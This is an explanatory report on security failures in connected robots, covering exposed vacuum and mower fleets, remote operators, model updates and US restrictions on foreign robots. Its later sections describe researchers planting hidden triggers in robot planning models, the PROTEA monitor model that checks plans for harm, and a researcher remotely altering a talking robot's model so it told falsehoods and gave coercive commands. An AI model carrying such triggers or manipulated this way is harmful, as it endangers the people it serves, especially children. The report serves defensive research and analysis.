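A hypothetical company has three cleaning robots in use. Robot 1 belongs to a family, robot 2 to a dentist and robot 3 to a retired teacher. All three send their data to one message broker, each under its own topic, and receive commands there. The family's phone connects to the broker with a valid credential and requests robot 1's data. A well-configured broker checks that robot 1 is listed under the family's account, then delivers the data. If the phone requests robot 2's data, the broker refuses.

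Without the list, the broker still accepts the family's credential as genuine and also sends them pictures from the dentist's waiting room. The family doesn't need to know that robot 2 exists, because common broker software lets a client subscribe to every topic with a single request. Sending commands requires a separate permission. If the company has left that unrestricted too, the family can start the teacher's robot or turn on its camera.

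Encrypting the connections would stop someone between the robot and the broker from reading the messages, but it would not protect the dentist or the teacher, because the broker decrypts the messages and passes them to any client it accepts.

The company could also mistakenly give all three robots the same credential. The broker then couldn't distinguish the robots, so it couldn't limit each one to its own topic. To fix this, the company would have to replace the credential on every robot as well as restore the list.

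Malwarebytes' *An AI plush toy exposed thousands of private chats with children* (2026) reported that the AI toy maker Bondu let anyone with a Google account into its web console without checking whether they had permission to see the data. Two researchers who logged in this way could read about 50,000 chats between children and their toys.

### The DJI Romo

The Romo is a robot vacuum with a camera and a microphone, made by the Chinese drone company DJI. In February 2026 Sammy Azdoufal, who leads AI strategy at a holiday rental company, wanted to steer his new Romo with a PlayStation controller. He wrote an app that connected to DJI's servers using his own vacuum's private token. About 7,000 vacuums responded, according to Digitpatrox's *The DJI Romo robovac had security so poor*, a repost of an investigation by The Verge. DroneXL (2026) explained that DJI's message broker let any authenticated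 client read any topic, or message channel.

Azdoufal demonstrated his access to a reporter from The Verge on February 10. Every three seconds, each vacuum sent a message that included its serial number, the rooms it was cleaning and the obstacles it had met. The reporter wondered whether the AI tool behind the app had made the robots up, so he asked a colleague in another country, who had been reviewing a Romo, for its serial number. Azdoufal could see that this vacuum was cleaning the living room with 80% of its battery left. Within minutes he also had an accurate floor plan of the colleague's home.

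Published counts range from 6,700 to more than 10,000, but they are consistent. Nine minutes into the demonstration, Azdoufal's laptop had listed 6,700 devices in 24 countries. Popular Science's *Man accidentally gains control of 7,000 robot vacuums* gives the number of other people's vacuums as nearly 7,000, which most outlets rounded up to 7,000. The total exceeds 10,000 only if it includes DJI's portable power stations, which TechRadar reported were sending their status to the same system. Popular Science quoted a social media post that referred to "over 10 000 robots", which apparently counted the power stations as robots.

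The evidence that a stranger could read a Romo's status and floor plan is strong, because the reporter watched Azdoufal do this with a colleague's vacuum. The evidence that a stranger could drive a Romo or watch through its camera is weaker. DJI had already blocked some access by the time of the demonstration, so Azdoufal could not drive the colleague's vacuum or use its camera or microphone. He showed live video from his own Romo without entering its security PIN, and said he had earlier tested remote control and live video with a friend. DJI acknowledged a "theoretical potential" for unauthorised access to live video. DroneXL mentioned a researcher driving strangers' vacuums and watching their living rooms, which is more than Azdoufal demonstrated.

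DJI first told The Verge that it had fixed the problem the week before. Malwarebytes' *Hobby coder accidentally creates vacuum robot army* notes that this statement arrived about half an hour before the demonstration. DJI later said that a February 8 patch had not reached all its servers and that a second patch on February 10 completed the fix. By the next morning, Azdoufal could not access any robot, including his own. He said two other flaws remained: the missing PIN check and one that The Verge considered too serious to describe. DJI promised to fix the undescribed flaw within weeks, according to DroneXL.

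DJI's account of possible misuse changed slightly. In February it attributed nearly all the suspicious activity to researchers testing their own devices, with "only a handful of potential exceptions". Its March statement, *Security and Continuous Improvement*, does not mention the exceptions and reports no evidence that anyone misused customers' data. Owners can't check either statement because the relevant records are on DJI's servers.

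DJI also says it found the flaw itself in late January, before two outside researchers reported it. Azdoufal doubts this. If DJI is right, it knew for at least a week before releasing the first patch that strangers could reach cameras in people's homes. DJI treated Azdoufal better than it had treated an earlier researcher. DroneDJ's *DJI fixes ROMO security bug that exposed thousands of homes* (2026) reported in March that the company had promised him $30,000. According to DroneXL, DJI promised the same sum in 2017 to Kevin Finisterre, who later worked on the Unitree flaws, and then threatened him with legal action.

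### The Hookii mower and two other consumer robots

In March 2026, *Cybersecurity AI* described a more serious failure at Hookii, whose Neomow lawnmower has a camera, a laser scanner and satellite positioning. Researchers from Alias Robotics and elsewhere first took over a test mower through a maintenance service that was open without a login on the local network. The mower contained a broker credential shared by every Hookii robot. The broker still had its factory administrator login, which let the team list 267 connected robots and their internet addresses.

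The paper says the team confirmed it could send commands to any of these robots, but does not describe the team sending any to other people's mowers. The fleet is probably larger than 267. A log from the test mower dates from late December, when most lawnmowers in the northern hemisphere are in storage.

The test mower sent its location every 30 seconds and its operating status every five seconds, without encryption. The location effectively reveals the owner's address. The mower also had a cellular modem, and the team found no documented way for an owner to turn the modem off, so blocking the mower on the home router would not necessarily keep it offline.

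Someone may already have been monitoring the broker's traffic. A client using an address from a Slovenian internet provider had stayed connected for 49 days and downloaded 725 MB, about 11 times as much as it had sent. A mower would mostly send data, so this client looks more like a monitoring program. The paper does not identify the client, which might have belonged to a dealer, a contractor or an intruder.

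The other two products had weaknesses that an attacker would mostly exploit at close range. Hypershell's powered exoskeleton, which helps people walk, broadcasts a Bluetooth address from which anyone nearby can work out its device number. Hypershell's server gave the owner's email address and usage history to anyone who sent it that number. The exoskeleton also accepted Bluetooth connections without authentication, and its commands include motor control. HOBOT's window-cleaning robot also accepted commands from any phone in range, and the team warned that an attacker might switch off its suction while it was on a window.

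HOBOT uses the cloud platform Gizwits, which also serves other manufacturers. A request made with HOBOT's credentials once returned the technical description of another company's air conditioner. The team couldn't reproduce this, but it would mean separation had failed between companies' products as well as between owners.

Alias Robotics tried to contact all three makers. Hypershell replied that it was "not pursuing vulnerability disclosure reports", and the paper records no fix from any of them. The team decided not to request CVE numbers because it considered the system ineffective at getting flaws fixed. Without those numbers, the findings are harder for owners to discover.

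### Shark vacuums

The largest of the four cases involved vacuums from the Massachusetts company SharkNinja. A researcher who calls himself tokay0 took apart a Shark vacuum and extracted its certificate, the digital credential the vacuum used to connect to Amazon's cloud service, AWS. According to Malwarebytes' *Shark vacuum flaw exposes cameras, home maps and Wi-Fi passwords* (2026), the certificate allowed a client to read and send messages for any Shark device in the same AWS region, a geographical cluster of Amazon's data centres. Tom's Hardware reported that someone with the certificate could also run commands with root access on other vacuums.

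Tokay0 tested this on two vacuums he had bought and gained control of the second one. On models with the necessary hardware, an intruder could watch live video from the camera and get the stored map of the home and the Wi-Fi password. The password could remain useful to an intruder even after the owner threw the vacuum away, unless the owner changed the password.

During 24 hours of monitoring in one AWS region, tokay0 saw more than 1.5 million serial numbers. About 674,000 of them, or 44%, gave a reply linked to the vacuums' command feature. *Security vulnerability found in Shark robot vacuum* (Rogerson, 2026) describes these as responses to a "command probe", which suggests that the researcher sent a test message to strangers' vacuums. Modern Robotics describes the devices only as seen on the network. Neither account shows that the researcher took control of any of them. The remaining 56%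 may not have had the feature or may not have replied that day. Other AWS regions may have contained vulnerable vacuums too.

Tokay0 reported the flaw on March 1, and SharkNinja acknowledged the report that month, according to CyberInsider. He published his findings on July 13, when the flaw was still open. SharkNinja fixed it on July 20 and later told Vacuum Wars that it had "completely addressed" the problem (*Shark Robot Vacuum Security Vulnerability Report from Researcher*, 2026). The fix was in the cloud, so owners did not need to install anything.

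The method still worked for a week after publication, which gave potential attackers time to use it. Publication also seems to have prompted SharkNinja to fix the flaw after months of private contact had not, although the company may already have been preparing the fix. There is no public evidence that criminals used the flaw.

### Energize Lab's talking robots

Energize Lab makes Eiliko, a small desktop robot that holds conversations using a large language model. In October 2026, The Verge reported that Azdoufal had gained access to the company's servers as well. TechSpot's *Eiliko robot maker Energize Lab left its entire fleet of 68,000 robots* (2026) reports that this access covered 13 million conversations from what appeared to be every active Eiliko, along with more than 31,000 profiles of children.

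These records were more intimate than a floor plan, because the service analysed what people told the robot and compiled profiles of their relationships and personalities. When Azdoufal searched the conversations for the word "suicide", he found passages where users asked about death.

A reporter bought an Eiliko and talked to it for 10 minutes, and Azdoufal had the complete transcript within minutes. The robot had told the reporter, "Your secrets are safe with me." Energize Lab promised in its documents that it encrypted voice recordings and deleted them immediately after processing (Bliźniuk, 2026, *Ta zabawka może szpiegować wasze dzieci. Słodki robot nie dba o prywatność*). That promise did not rule out keeping written transcripts, but TechSpot reported that the service had also stored short audio recordings and photographs of children at publicly accessible web addresses.

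Azdoufal also changed what the reporter's Eiliko said by remotely altering its memory and how its language model responded. The robot then called the reporter by the wrong name, described an invented fatal car crash involving the reporter's parents, and argued that the Earth is flat. It still warned against getting into a stranger's car, so some safeguards worked. After a later change, it gave sexually explicit and coercive commands. A desktop robot can't do much physical harm, but a child may trust what it says.

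The published accounts explain this flaw less precisely than the others. Bliźniuk describes the servers as open to anyone who knew where to look, so Energize Lab may have failed at authentication as well as authorisation. Azdoufal and journalists wrote to more than 10 email addresses and contacted employees on LinkedIn, but the company did not reply. Neither TechSpot nor Bliźniuk reports a fix.

### Robots seen, reachable and commanded

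| Case | Robots seen | Robots reachable | Robots commanded in tests | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DJI Romo, February | 6,700 in nine minutes; about 7,000 in total | All for status and maps; all for driving and video before DJI's first restrictions, according to Azdoufal | Azdoufal's own and, by his account, a friend's | February 8 and 10 |
| Hookii Neomow, March | 267 | 267, according to *Cybersecurity AI* | None reported beyond the test mower | None reported |
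| Shark vacuums, July | More than 1.5 million serial numbers in one region | Possibly about 674,000, unconfirmed | One, which the researcher owned | July 20 |
| Energize Lab Eiliko, October | About 68,000 | All, according to Azdoufal | One, which a reporter owned | None reported |

Researchers will command only a few robots, however serious the flaw is, because taking over a stranger's robot to demonstrate the flaw would be unethical and probably illegal. They show that a command works on one or two robots and infer that it works on others with the same permissions. This inference is reasonable for robots of the same model and software version, but less certain for a fleet like Shark's, whose models differ in hardware and may differ in software.

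### What AI assistants contributed

Azdoufal used Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding agent, to work out how DJI's app communicated with its servers and to build his own app, work that used to require experience in reverse engineering. The broker delivered other people's data as soon as the app requested it, so the agent did not have to devise a way past DJI's defences. Lichtenberg (2026) argued in *One man accidentally gained access to thousands of robot vacuums* that such tools allow people with less technical knowledge to find and exploit flaws. Azdoufal is only a partial example, because he is a software engineer, though not a security specialist.

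Alias Robotics gave its AI tool, CAI, a larger role. Starting with only each product's name, CAI searched for connections, tested them and developed attacks while a person supervised. It helped find 38 flaws in the three products in about seven hours, which the team estimated would have taken experts 33 hours.

The paper's summary makes a stronger claim, that finding the flaws would previously have taken months of specialised research, but its own figures do not support this. In the one human assessment it reports, an independent team examined the exoskeleton and got similar results in about five hours. The paper also acknowledges that its times were not controlled measurements, and Alias Robotics has a commercial interest in CAI. Cutting the time from 33 hours to seven is still important, particularly because several copies of the tool can work at once. Many consumer robots may have escaped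 scrutiny mainly because few qualified people had time to examine them.

AI can also help makers find these errors first. Modern Robotics reported that Anthropic's researchers had Claude search a body of code, and it found 11 of 21 known logic bugs without hints. Logic bugs make software do the wrong thing without crashing, and older automated tools struggle to detect them. A missing ownership check is this kind of bug, because the server appears to work normally for every customer. Makers have an advantage over outside researchers because they can give an AI model the server's code and its complete list of permissions.

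### What remains after the server is fixed

DJI's patches stopped other customers from reading a Romo's data but did not remove DJI's own access. The Verge asked what would prevent a DJI employee from looking into a home if a customer could do it with an app written by AI. DJI replied that it encrypted connections and stored the data in the United States. That did not answer the question, since Azdoufal had been able to see devices in several regions from Barcelona.

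A stranger watching through a robot's camera is harder to hold accountable than an employee of the manufacturer, though the owner would notice little difference. Regulators can investigate the manufacturer and customers can sue it, but an intruder may be impossible to identify. A poorly secured server also gives far more people access.

Undisclosed access by the maker tends to last, because a company that can run commands on its customers' robots may see this as a useful support tool and keep it indefinitely. SharkNinja had good reason to remove the excessive permissions once it knew about them. The unrestricted certificate was a vulnerability, but the ability to run commands with root access from the cloud was also a backdoor if SharkNinja built it in without telling owners. Most people who buy a vacuum with a phone app expect its status to pass through the maker's server, but they may not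 expect the maker to be able to run any program on the vacuum.

Better design could reduce the risks from both intruders on the server and the maker's employees. If the robot encrypted its video with a key held only on the owner's phone, neither could watch it. The robot could also require the owner's phone to sign sensitive commands, such as turning on the camera. The maker's engineers would then need the owner's help to diagnose some faults, and an owner who lost the phone might have to set up the robot again. The maker would also have to give up the power to install software without the owner's approval, because an update could remove these protections.

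This would not work for Eiliko's conversations as long as its language model runs on a server, because the model has to process readable text. Eiliko's owners would still depend on Energize Lab and its suppliers to limit who can read the conversations and to delete them.

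## How updates, AI models and remote operators came to share control

Azdoufal remotely changed how a reporter's Eiliko talked. A manufacturer can make the same kind of change to its own robots legally, and often without telling the owner. It can also send new software, or have an employee operate the robot directly. An owner may therefore share control with the maker, the AI model's supplier and sometimes a remote worker, even if every connection is secure.

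### What a learned model changes

In a conventional robot, engineers write the rules that link sensor readings to movements. An inspector can find the line of code that stops the machine when a person comes too close and check whether an update changed it. A learned model has no such line. Training adjusts its weights, which can number in the billions, until the model turns camera images and a spoken request into suitable actions. Nobody can yet reliably predict from the weights alone what the robot will do in a particular room, so people mostly find out by testing it.

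Embodied AI systems, which sense and act in the physical world through a machine such as a robot, often divide the work between models. One plans the task as a list of steps, such as walking to the kitchen and picking up a cup, and another turns each step into joint movements. Either can run on the robot or on a server. *The Robot Is Not the Problem*, a 2026 essay in Innovation & Infrastructure Review by the infrastructure-risk specialist Mothusi Pahl, argues that the models are usually too large to fit on the robot, so makers deliver them as a cloud service. That is probably too sweeping, since the US company 1X's product page, *NEO*, advertises a powerful onboard computer and a built-in language model for its household humanoid.

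### Changing a robot after the sale

A maker can replace a model's weights with an over-the-air update, like other software. The owner may see a new version number and a line about improved performance. Because many behaviours depend on the same weights, training a robot to fold towels better could also unintentionally change how it moves around a child. Some makers present changes in a robot's behaviour as a benefit. Tomorrow's World Today reported that 1X designed its Neo humanoid to gain abilities through use and software updates, and 1X has announced that the robot is starting to learn on its own. Buyers of such a robot can't get a complete list of what it will do, because it is meant to gain abilities after they buy it.

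If the model runs on a server, the maker can change how the robot behaves without sending it an update, either by switching to a different model or by editing the standing instructions that accompany each request. One sentence in those instructions might tell the model to ask before opening a closed door. Deleting it would change every robot in the fleet at its next request, but the version number on each robot would stay the same. A maker that rents the model from another company may not control such changes. Pahl points out that even a maker acting in good faith does not control all the cloud services, firmware and chips its product depends on.

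During teleoperation, a person rather than the AI model controls the robot, but makers record what operators do and train the next model on the recordings. The way an employee loads one family's dishwasher may therefore influence how robots behave in other homes.

### Neo's remote operators

1X began taking orders for Neo in October 2025. The robot is 5 feet 6 inches (168 cm) tall, weighs 66 pounds (30 kg) and costs $20,000, or $499 a month to rent. 1X planned to deliver the first ones in 2026, mainly in the United States, and to expand to other countries from 2027.

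Neo works autonomously by default, according to 1X, but its owner can schedule a session with a "1X Expert" for a chore it has not learned. *For $20,000, a humanoid robot will do your household chores for you* (Merritt, 2025) describes the expert as a 1X employee in a virtual-reality headset with access to the robot's body and cameras. Neo performed no tasks autonomously in a test with a Wall Street Journal reporter, but the test took place before the robot went on sale and is weak evidence of what it can do now. However, OODA Loop reported in 2026 that 1X had still not specified which functions would be fully autonomous.

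1X has said that its experts are trained staff in the United States and that the owner must agree each time one connects. An expert can make the robot do most of what it is physically capable of. Road to VR's *In-home Helper Robot 'NEO' Uses Remote VR Operators to Help with Chores* reported that Neo can't pick up hot, sharp or very heavy items, that owners can keep it out of parts of the home, and that the software may be able to blur people. Bernt Børnich, the company's chief executive, presented privacy as a sliding scale on which owners who share more data get a more useful robot.

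Lighted rings on Neo's ears change colour when an expert is in control. This helps the owner, but a visitor or a child may not know what the colour means. It is unclear whether the rings are wired to the remote connection or controlled by ordinary software. If software controls them, anyone who can update Neo could operate it without changing the colour.

Reports differ on how owners consent to remote operation. Ynetnews' *NEO* reported that the first buyers must accept a contract letting employees see into their homes and control the robot, while BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger* reported that this happens only on request. Both could be true if the contract permits sessions in general and the owner schedules each one. Owners can opt out of having their data used to improve Neo, according to the company's answers in TechRadar's *Neo robot sounds like the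 answer to our home chore prayers*. The documents buyers accepted when they paid the $200 deposit did not include all of this information. 1X's *Pre-Order Terms* (2025) do not mention remote operators, and the company's privacy policy from the same week mainly covers its website and orders. 1X presents the full terms of sale only at purchase, but buyers who dislike them can still get the deposit back within 14 days of the invitation to order.

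1X has disclosed the expert sessions, so they are not a backdoor. BGR notes that supporters compare the experts to the cleaners and plumbers whom people already let into their homes. Unlike a cleaner, though, an expert works out of sight, and Neo stays in the house afterward with its cameras and its Wi-Fi, Bluetooth and 5G connections. Owners can also use a phone and a headset to pilot Neo from anywhere. Someone who stole an owner's password, as intruders apparently did with Ecovacs vacuums, might be able to control Neo, including its hands.

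### Remote assistance for robotaxis

Robotaxi companies give their remote workers less direct control, but these workers influence vehicles that weigh far more and travel on public roads. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), a report from the office of US Senator Edward J. Markey, is based on the answers of seven self-driving vehicle companies to letters he sent on February 3, 2026. When a vehicle's software cannot determine with confidence how to proceed, remote workers at most of the companies answer its queries or approve a manoeuvre, but they do not steer or brake. Tesla's workers can also take over and drive at up to 10 mph.

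Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, says in *Advice, not control* (2026) that its remote agents respond to requests from the car, whose software can reject their advice. About 70 agents were on duty worldwide at any time, for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles that provided more than 400,000 rides a week. Even if all 70 had worked without a break, they could have given each ride less than two minutes of help on average. The cars therefore do most of the driving themselves, but the figures don't show how often they ask for help, and all seven companies refused to tell Markey.

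In its letter to the senator, Waymo acknowledged that some US staff can do one thing beyond giving advice, which is to prompt a stopped car to move forward at 2 mph to leave a traffic lane. They had done this only in training, according to Reuters' *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026).

About half of Waymo's agents work abroad. The company's chief safety officer told a Senate hearing that some are in the Philippines, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). Those abroad must hold a local driving licence but not a US one. The typical one-way delay is 250 milliseconds for agents abroad and 150 for those in the United States. A car at 30 mph travels about 3.4 metres in 250 milliseconds, and the agent's answer takes just as long to arrive. The delay matters little if the car has stopped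 to wait for advice, but more if it is moving or other traffic is approaching.

All seven companies told Markey that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. His office cited a US National Transportation Safety Board investigation that casts doubt on this. A Waymo vehicle relied on incorrect information from a remote agent and illegally passed a school bus that had its stop sign out. The office asked whether the agent lacked a US licence or saw outdated images, but it had no evidence of either. A more basic problem with separating advice from control is that a car asks for help when its software is unsure, which is when it is least able to recognise a wrong answer.

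Several companies design their vehicles to stop safely, typically at the side of the road, if they lose contact with the remote worker. This works only if the vehicle can pull over without help.

Markey's office described remote assistance as largely unknown to the public before its investigation, although Waymo had published an outline of it in 2024. Neither the senator's report nor Waymo's article mentions any signal to passengers or pedestrians that a remote agent is advising the car. Neo's lights give people nearby more information, if they know what the lights mean.

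### Approved on Monday, updated on Tuesday

Suppose a care home buys a robot to carry laundry and meal trays. On Monday the home's safety officer has colleagues step into the robot's path 300 times, and it stops every time. By a common statistical rule, she can be 95% confident that the robot would fail in fewer than 1 in 100 such encounters. She records the software version and approves the robot for the corridors.

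At three o'clock on Tuesday morning, the maker sends new weights to help the robot get through half-open doors. It trained them mostly on recordings from warehouses, where workers step aside when a robot approaches. The robot now handles doors better, but it also passes closer to people standing in doorways, including residents with walking frames, who cannot step aside quickly.

The officer can still learn something from Monday's tests, because the new model was probably developed from the old one. But she can no longer rely on the 1 in 100 figure, and she may not know that the model has changed. If the model had been on the maker's server, it could have changed while the version number in her notes stayed correct.

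On Wednesday the robot bumps into a resident and keeps pushing forward. A nurse presses stop in the app, but that command works only if the maker's server is running and no intruder has locked out the operator, as one could on the Vision 60. She may have to press a button on the robot instead.

The officer then wants to know what the robot saw and why it continued. The detailed logs are on the maker's servers, so she has to ask the company whose update may have caused the accident. The company may answer honestly, but she has no independent record to check its answer against.

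Before buying the robot, the care home could have asked the maker to hold each update until the home accepts it, release it first to one robot in an empty corridor, and keep the old version available. It could also have asked for a copy of the robot's logs to be stored on its own computers. Whatever the legal rules on updates require, the officer also needs to know when a cloud model or its instructions change. Delaying every update would be a mistake, because some fix security flaws that intruders already know about. It would help if makers sent urgent security fixes separately from new model weights.

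Pahl recommends settling much of this in the contract. He distinguishes the result a customer pays for, such as an inspection report, from the record of everything the robot perceived while producing it. Many service agreements let the maker train its models on that record. He advises customers to insist on owning it, to allow training only under a limited, revocable licence, and to ask where the maker processes the data and when it would hand it to a government. These terms suit a port or a refinery with bargaining power better than a family buying one robot. They also do not help a customer check whether the maker is keeping its promises.

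He argues more persuasively that the country of manufacture is a poor guide to who controls a robot. A robot built in the United States can run a model that a foreign company trained or hosts. Its buyer would need to trust that company as well as the manufacturer.

### Hidden triggers and a model that checks plans

Researchers have hidden triggers in models that plan robot tasks, so that a model behaves normally until a particular input appears. The 300 tests in the care home would probably miss such a trigger, because they cover only the situations the officer thought to try. One of the researchers, Adnan Siraj Rakin of Binghamton University, warned that many robotics companies use models trained by third parties (Patel, 2026, *Hidden Trigger Words Can Make AI-Controlled Robots Misbehave, Researchers Warn*). The researchers compromised the models themselves, so their demonstrations are not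 evidence of triggers in robots on sale.

The same group developed a defence that does not depend on finding the trigger. *PROTEA* (Altaweel, Al Nahian and colleagues, 2026) uses a second language model to check a robot's plan for signs of harm. The university publicised the work in October 2026. Some harmful plans are hard to recognise because each step looks harmless. For example, a robot might put someone's medicine in a box and, many steps later, throw the box away.

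To test the defence, the team took 750 ordinary household plans from a simulator and inserted harmful behaviour into them. In the hardest cases, at least five harmless steps separated the harmful ones. The simplest method gave the judge the whole plan and a description of the home at once. PROTEA first removes irrelevant objects from the description, then has the judge examine one step at a time while a running record tracks where everything is, including the medicine in the box.

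The team tested six models as judges. With the simplest method, the three weakest caught 51%, 53% and 79% of the harmful plans. Removing irrelevant objects raised their detection rates by up to about 30% on the harder plans, and they did best overall with PROTEA. With PROTEA, the three stronger models improved very little and raised many more false alarms.

| Judge | Harmful plans caught: whole plan | Harmful plans caught: PROTEA | Flagged plans that were harmful: whole plan | Flagged plans that were harmful: PROTEA |
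|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 94.0% | 92.4% | 90.2% | 80.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 85.5% | 85.6% | 96.3% | 75.4% |
| Grok-3-mini | 95.5% | 94.6% | 92.9% | 68.9% |

With PROTEA, which has a model judge a plan one step at a time, 31% of the plans that Grok-3-mini flagged were harmless, compared with 7% when it evaluated the whole plan at once. Judging steps separately made the stronger models too quick to flag actions such as walking towards a bin or throwing away clean towels.

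In a real home, an even larger share of alarms would be false, because nearly all plans there are harmless. If a judge wrongly flagged 5% of harmless plans, a robot that did 20 chores a day would stop needlessly about once a day, and its owner might soon switch the judge off.

PROTEA is promising as an extra check, but it cannot yet replace trust in the model's supplier. Altaweel and colleagues inserted the harmful steps themselves rather than using plans from a model with a hidden trigger. The judges they tested are also well behind the best models of late 2026, which may make fewer mistakes of both kinds. A harder problem is that the method depends on a trustworthy judge. If a robot maker rents the planner and the judge from the same company, that company would be checking its own work and could change either model overnight.

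### Could monitoring laws make built-in access normal?

Governments could also give makers a reason to build in access. *From Chat Control to Robot Control* (Akalin and Giaretta, 2026) examines a 2022 European Commission proposal against child sexual abuse material. Critics call it Chat Control because its original version would have let authorities order messaging services to scan private communications, including encrypted ones. In late 2025 the Council of the EU, which represents national governments, removed that power from its own version. Negotiations were still under way when Akalin and Giaretta wrote.

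Their argument starts with the proposal's broad definition of a communication service, which covers services that let people exchange information directly over a network. This arguably includes telepresence robots such as AV1, a small robot that takes the place of an absent child in a classroom. More than 1,600 AV1s were active across Europe in December 2021. Even without a scanning mandate, providers would have to assess the risk of abuse on their service, including any risk that remains after precautions. That risk can never reach zero, so Akalin and Giaretta expect companies to add monitoring to show compliance.

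To monitor encrypted conversations, a robot would have to give some program access to the sound or video before it is encrypted. Akalin and Giaretta argue that it is "virtually impossible to design a backdoor that admits only legitimate actors", because keys leak and access controls fail. The Go1 and Hookii mower cases support this argument. Akalin and Giaretta also fear that makers would present access they already wanted as a legal requirement, and that people would gradually accept it as normal.

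The first part of the argument is the weakest because the proposal does not mention robots and excludes services in which communication is only a minor feature, which should rule out most vacuums and lawnmowers. Akalin and Giaretta write that they want to prevent such a future, not predict it. Their warning is still useful for telepresence and care robots, whose main purpose may be to carry private conversations. If a law required monitoring and this was disclosed, the monitoring would no longer be a backdoor in the strict sense, but people in the room could be overheard just as easily.

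### The case for remote access

Makers need some remote access to repair robots, because a robot that nobody can update keeps every flaw it shipped with. SharkNinja's cloud fix protected even owners who had never heard of the flaw. The Go1 still has its tunnel software because Unitree apparently never sent an update to remove it.

The argument is even stronger for safety recalls. Suppose a maker discovers that a software error can make its humanoid fall while carrying something on the stairs. A recall letter would miss people who had moved or bought the robot second-hand. The maker could instead remotely stop the robots from using stairs until an update was ready, and the update could then reach most of the fleet overnight.

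A remote worker may also be the only person able to help in an emergency. Waymo has a US-based team that coordinates with emergency services and manages the aftermath of collisions, since the car has no driver for a firefighter to talk to. The Robot Report published a more ambitious case for teleoperation, in which people could work remotely through robots in homes, hotels and care facilities. An operator's judgement could make an early household robot useful long before its model could work safely alone.

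The same channels can spread a maker's mistakes. A faulty update sent to a whole fleet overnight can make every robot fall, and a stop command meant for emergencies could disable robots that a hospital needs. The maker may also go bankrupt, change owners or receive a government order it cannot refuse. These risks last as long as the channels exist, even if the current staff never misuse them.

Most of the benefits of remote access do not require permanent access to everything. A maker can fix how a robot handles stairs without seeing through its cameras, and a remote stop command need not let anyone move the robot. An engineer who has to see a fault could request a session that the owner approves and that ends automatically, much as 1X describes for Neo. Updates are the hardest to limit this way. Owners would need to be able to refuse an update, and makers would have to let independent testers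 examine it first.

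## Government restrictions on foreign-made robots, 2025 to 2026

Since July 28, 2026, the US government has kept most new models of foreign-made mobile robots off the American market, whether or not anyone has found a flaw in them. This restriction is blunter than contracts or better engineering, which can limit what a maker does to a robot after the sale.

### From one company to a whole category

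Concern in Congress centred on Unitree. In May 2025 John Moolenaar, who had called the tunnel in Unitree's Go1 robot intentional, and other members asked the administration to investigate the company. House members discussed the risks of Chinese robots again at a hearing on March 17, 2026. The restriction that followed was imposed without a vote in Congress and does not name Unitree.

It came from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates radio equipment. Nearly every electronic device emits radio energy, so most need the FCC's authorisation before anyone can import, market or sell them in the United States. Under a 2019 law, the FCC keeps a Covered List of equipment that poses an unacceptable risk to national security. Equipment on the list cannot get a new authorisation, so the FCC can block products such as vacuum cleaners from the US market.

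On July 27, 2026, a group of agencies convened by the White House sent the FCC a formal determination that foreign-produced "advanced robotic devices" were too great a risk. The FCC (2026), which does not choose what goes on the list, concluded that the law required it to add them and did so the next day in notice DA 26-786, which took effect immediately. Goel, Inman and colleagues (2026), in *Tip of the Spear*, an alert from the law firm Holland & Knight, called the process "brutally fast" and hard to undo in court.

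The first entries on the FCC's Covered List, in March 2021, covered equipment from five named Chinese companies, including Huawei and ZTE. *The FCC Covered List* (Badgi, 2026), an October analysis for the think tank CSIS, describes how the list expanded from specific high-risk suppliers to entire categories of foreign-produced technology. The FCC added foreign drones, the first such category, on December 22, 2025, and routers on March 23, 2026. It added robots on the same day as power inverters, which connect solar panels and batteries to the electricity grid.

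The earlier listings suggest that the robot rule will change. The FCC updated the drone entry four times in its first seven months, and the entry now exempts toy drones, among others. The FCC also replaced its definition of a power inverter after just over three weeks. The drone restrictions may also indicate how the robot rule will affect trade. James (2026), in *Foreign-made robot vacuums caught up in FCC robot ban*, reported that Chinese exports of civilian drones to the United States fell by 60% to 70% year over year after the listing of DJI, the largest maker.

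### What counts as an advanced robotic device

Steptoe's *FCC Adds Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List*, a law firm's guide, reproduces the definition. It covers a mobile machine that meets all four of these conditions:

1. It can move, navigate or avoid obstacles on the ground.
2. It operates at a distance from a human operator or supervisor, in response to commands, sensor data or both.
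3. It weighs more than 4.4 pounds (2 kg), including any docking station.
4. It contains a sensor that perceives its surroundings, a network component capable of at least 200 kilobits per second in either direction, and software that controls its navigation, data collection or remote operation.

The software can run on the robot or elsewhere, and the definition explicitly includes AI model weights. The network condition depends on how fast the robot can send data, even if it never sends data that fast. The G1's status reports need only a tiny fraction of the required speed, but the G1 meets the condition because its Wi-Fi is capable of far more. A robot with no network component would fall outside the definition.

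The definition excludes road vehicles with network connections, vehicles that run only on rails, drones, underwater vehicles, medical devices and robots fixed in place. On August 20 the FCC clarified that the definition may include automated guided vehicles, which carry goods around warehouses and factories, even if they only follow set paths, according to Crowell & Moring's *FCC Clarifies Covered List for Power Inverters and Advanced Robotic Devices* (2026). The law firm Cooley (2026) concluded that the rule appears to apply to many robot vacuums and lawnmowers.

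| Machine | Would a new foreign-produced model be covered? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Unitree G1 and Go2 | Yes | The definition names humanoids and quadrupeds |
| DJI Romo and Shark vacuums | Apparently | They navigate by themselves, and the dock counts towards the weight |
| Hookii Neomow | Apparently | It is a heavy, connected machine that works unattended |
| ABB IRB 140 | No | The arm is fixed in place |
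| Waymo robotaxi | No | Connected vehicles are excluded |
| Hypershell exoskeleton | Probably not | It moves with its wearer, not at a distance from an operator |
| Energize Lab Eiliko | Probably not | It is a small desktop robot, likely under the weight limit |

Some machines outside the definition can do serious harm, as the ABB and Eiliko cases showed. The definition describes machines that could move around a sensitive site with a camera, which fits a concern about spying on power plants better than one about privacy at home.

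### When a robot is "foreign-produced"

The FCC says the listing is based on where a robot is produced, but moving final assembly to the United States is not enough to exempt a robot. A robot counts as foreign-produced unless it qualifies as a "domestic end product" under federal purchasing rules. To qualify, it must be manufactured in the United States, and US-made components must account for more than 65% of its total component cost. The threshold rises to 75% in 2029.

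If a factory in Ohio builds a robot dog from $10,000 worth of parts, and $6,000 of that goes on American parts, the robot counts as foreign-produced, just like one shipped from China. With $7,000 of American parts, it would not count as foreign-produced until 2029. Motors and sensors often come from Asia, so some robots that their makers describe as American may count as foreign-produced.

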